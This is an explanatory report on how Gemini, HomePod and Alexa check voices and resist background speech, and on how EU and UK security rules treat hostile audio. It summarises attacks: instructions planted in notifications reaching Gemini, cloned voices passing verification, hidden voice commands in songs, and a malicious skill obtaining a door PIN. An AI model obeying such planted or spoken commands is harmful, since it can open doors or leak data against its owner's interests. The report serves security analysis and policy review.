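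Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked* says that Gemini will ask the owner to unlock the phone before it reads a calendar. Owners can choose weaker protection for messages. Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* lists three settings that together let Gemini read out and answer notifications on a locked phone. Someone who turns them on for the drive to work may forget that they also apply when the phone is lying on a desk. SafeBreach's planted instructions reached Gemini when it read notifications aloud.

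Apple requires a recognised voice before a HomePod will send or read messages, make calls or check a calendar. For some requests, the speaker may also send a notification to the owner's iPhone to authenticate the task, according to Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini*. This comes closest of the measures here to a separate confirmation on a smart speaker, but Apple doesn't list the requests that trigger it, so an owner can't tell in advance which ones it protects.

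Amazon's *What Are Alexa Profiles?* says that Alexa gives personal content to a voice it recognises. But anyone in the room can ask for the order history, according to Tom's Guide's *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid’s birthday*, which recommends voice profiles to limit this.

### How far do the companies trust a voice?

Google has been the most open about the weakness of voice recognition. Android phones once let the owner's voice unlock the whole phone. 9to5Google reported that Google warned users that "a similar voice or recording of your voice" could also unlock it, and that Google dropped the feature starting with the Pixel 3. Android Authority later reported that Google had removed it from every Android device. After that, a matched voice could bring up emails and calendar entries but not unlock the phone.

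Google's older help page on Voice Match for speakers similarly warned that a voice like the owner's might be able to send an email or view the calendar, and suggested that anyone uncomfortable with this turn off personal results. A later version, *Turn on voice recognition with Voice Match*, omits the warning but keeps the promise that the assistant won't give personal results to a voice "it doesn't recognize as yours". This is true but not very reassuring, since the danger is that the assistant will mistake someone else's voice for the owner's. For smart-home control, Google still says that Gemini is for convenience and not for safety or security.

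Amazon sounds more confident, saying that managing a voice ID "ensures that only recognized household members place orders with Alexa". Speaker verification can't ensure this, because many cloned voices pass even at strict thresholds.

Apple mainly discusses the opposite mistake, in which Siri fails to recognise its owner. Siri may ask who is speaking, and the person can answer with a name or start a request with "This is" and their name. Giving a name is fine for choosing a playlist, but if it were enough to open someone's messages, anyone could get past the check by giving that person's name. This may be one reason for the authentication on the iPhone.

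None of this advice gives owners a false-accept rate, so they have to decide whether to trust the check to protect their email without knowing whether it accepts one stranger in 20 or one in 10,000.

### Television and other background speech

Amazon has the best-documented measure against broadcasts that trigger voice assistants. In 2019, its engineers described software that compares the audio that woke a device with stored acoustic fingerprints of known adverts. The software also checks whether the same audio is arriving from many homes at once, so it can catch broadcasts that haven't been fingerprinted. This approach is suited to adverts like Burger King's, but it does much less against a podcast that people play at different times and nothing against a loudspeaker aimed at one house.

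Google presents its recent work on background speech as a way to reduce interruptions, not as protection against attackers. In April 2026 it released a new version of Continued Conversation, which keeps the microphone open for a few seconds after each answer. Google (2026) says the new version is better at detecting "side-talk" between people and, once someone turns it on, works for everyone in the home, including guests. Android Authority has also reported fewer accidental wake-ups.

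According to the same release notes, Gemini can now carry out several different tasks from a single utterance. This saves the owner time but also makes it easier for a second voice to add a task to the owner's request.

### A wearable with no wake word

Some devices have no wake word. Bee, a wristband from a start-up that Amazon bought in 2025, listens throughout the day unless the wearer mutes it, and turns conversations into summaries, reminders and to-do lists. It is supposed to act on speech that nobody addressed to it, so it gets no protection from the checks that Google and Apple put so much effort into, which test whether a remark was meant for the device.

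An attacker near the wearer could try to plant a false reminder by saying something plausible, such as that Friday's appointment has moved. As long as the reminder only appears in a list, the wearer can check and delete it. The risk grows if an assistant with access to email or a calendar later treats that list as the wearer's wishes. Bee has said it doesn't keep the audio, which is good for the privacy of everyone nearby but leaves no recording to replay if an entry looks wrong.

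### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is a 2024 EU regulation on the security of products that contain software. It covers phones and speakers, as well as any cloud processing that the manufacturer provides and the product needs to work, such as speech recognition on Amazon's servers. Separate rules cover cars. The Act lists smart-home assistants and smart door locks as "important" products. Manufacturers can assess these products themselves only if they follow recognised standards.

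The main requirements of the EU Cyber Resilience Act do not apply until 11 December 2027, and products already on the market by then have to meet them only if the manufacturer later changes them substantially. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, including in older products. They must give a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This duty applies only when there is reliable evidence of a malicious attack, so a laboratory demonstration doesn't trigger it, and attacks through sound leave little evidence.

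From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to design products to limit their "attack surfaces", including external interfaces. The Act doesn't mention microphones, but a microphone that accepts commands from anyone almost certainly counts as an attack surface. A smart speaker needs a microphone, but its manufacturer could reduce the exposure, for example by blocking ultrasound or by having the speaker stop accepting commands sooner after each answer.

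Manufacturers will also have to keep a record of software components, test products regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay, and give researchers a way to report them. They must normally support products for at least five years. These duties suit ordinary software flaws better than adversarial audio. A patch can fix a flaw in a Bluetooth menu, but an attacker may still be able to find another recording that fools a speech recogniser after it has been retrained.

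Products must also reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, which the Act defines as those an attacker could use under practical operating conditions. A vulnerability in a smart speaker might not qualify if the attack works only on audio files fed to a copy of the speaker's model. It probably should qualify if the attack works on the finished product from across a kitchen, but no regulator has yet had to decide.

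### The AI Act's robustness article

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to describing the problem. It requires measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which include adversarial audio.

But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary consumer assistant isn't one. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Checking an enrolled owner's voice doesn't normally make a product high-risk either, because the list's entry on identifying people concerns remote systems that work without their active involvement. An assistant could become high-risk if its developer intended it to infer people's emotions from their voices, or if it served as a safety component in certain regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were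 originally due to start in August 2026.

The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. This requirement may cover the model used in an assistant, but it is meant to find large-scale risks. A developer could comply without testing whether sound from a television can make the assistant open someone's door.

### The UK rules and the ETSI standard

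The UK's connected-product rules, which have applied since 29 April 2024, are much narrower. Manufacturers must avoid universal or easily guessed default passwords, publish a way to report security problems, and state how long they will provide security updates. The rules do not include any requirements for checking inputs.

The UK took these three requirements from ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for consumer devices, but left out most of the rest. One of the omitted provisions requires software to validate data that arrives through user interfaces, programming interfaces or networks. Validation here means rejecting data of the wrong kind, and the standard's examples include a temperature sensor that receives an impossible reading. A song with a hidden voice command is valid audio, so a device could meet this provision and still obey the command.

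The standard includes audio in its definition of a physical interface and requires manufacturers to tell users about sensors such as microphones. But it does not mention hostile sound, and neither do the UK rules, the Cyber Resilience Act or the AI Act.

### Where the safeguards fall short

The PIN rule in Google's developer documentation covers windows, but researchers got Gemini to open one after the user said "thank you", and later after a spoken "yes". The rule applies to products that seek certification, so a window connected in some other way might not be covered. The manufacturer might also have registered the device as a shutter, which isn't on Google's list. Google's later fixes for planted instructions wouldn't stop a person in the room from asking Gemini to open the window.

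Amazon's claim about recognised household members conflicts with its list of excluded purchases. An owner could also reveal the Echo's door PIN to a malicious skill like the one in *Alexa versus Alexa*.

Google's staff have described the protection for locks in a way that doesn't match its developer rules. In *Can speakers only allow voice match users to activate Smart locks?*, a customer, jwizard95, asked about a stranger outside the house telling the speaker to open the door. A Google community specialist replied that Voice Match would block the stranger and that the lock would open once the assistant identified the owner's voice, but didn't mention the PIN that Google requires. The specialist added that the protection depended entirely on how the other companies that made the speaker and the lock had built in Google's technology.
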